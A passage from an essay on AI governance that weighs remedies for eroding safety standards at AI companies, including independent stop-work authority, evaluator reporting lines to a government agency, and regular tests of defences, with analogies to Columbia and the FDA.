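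Enforcement would be hard in any case. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points to the scale of the computing infrastructure that inspectors would have to watch. A US law would not bind Chinese developers, which is why Amodei pairs his plan with export controls on chips. Such a law may never be enacted. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passed.

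These objections apply more strongly to remedies for pressure, because those must bind every rival, which requires a law or an agreement. A company can fix its standards in advance, keep a record of anomalies and answer dissent in writing without anyone's permission. Those measures are therefore worth adopting even if pressure is the main cause, but being easy to adopt does not make them likely to be enough.

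### Remedies that work under both accounts

An independent power to stop work is the strongest candidate for a remedy that suits both accounts, if the people who hold it also control the safety standard. They have not spent years accepting earlier anomalies, and they lose nothing from a delay. The engineering authority proposed after *Columbia* would have had both powers. Amodei's plan separates them, with evaluators inside the company seeing the daily work and a government agency deciding whether to block it. The evaluators would need a direct line to the agency, or structural secrecy could keep the decisive facts from reaching it.

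Regular tests of each defence would also help under either account. They show when a precaution has worn away without producing an anomaly, and they provide evidence against a false belief that it still works. They require less agreement about the cause of drift than most other remedies do.

Independence has its own drawbacks. Outsiders understand the technology less well than the people who built it, and someone who loses nothing by waiting may refuse too often. Companies would then have a strong incentive to look for ways around the rule.

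An independent authority can also face production pressure. The FDA sells no drugs, but its approvals still clustered before its deadlines. An AI agency given 60 or 90 days to examine a model could face the same pressure. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having the waiting period continue automatically until the agency finished its examination.
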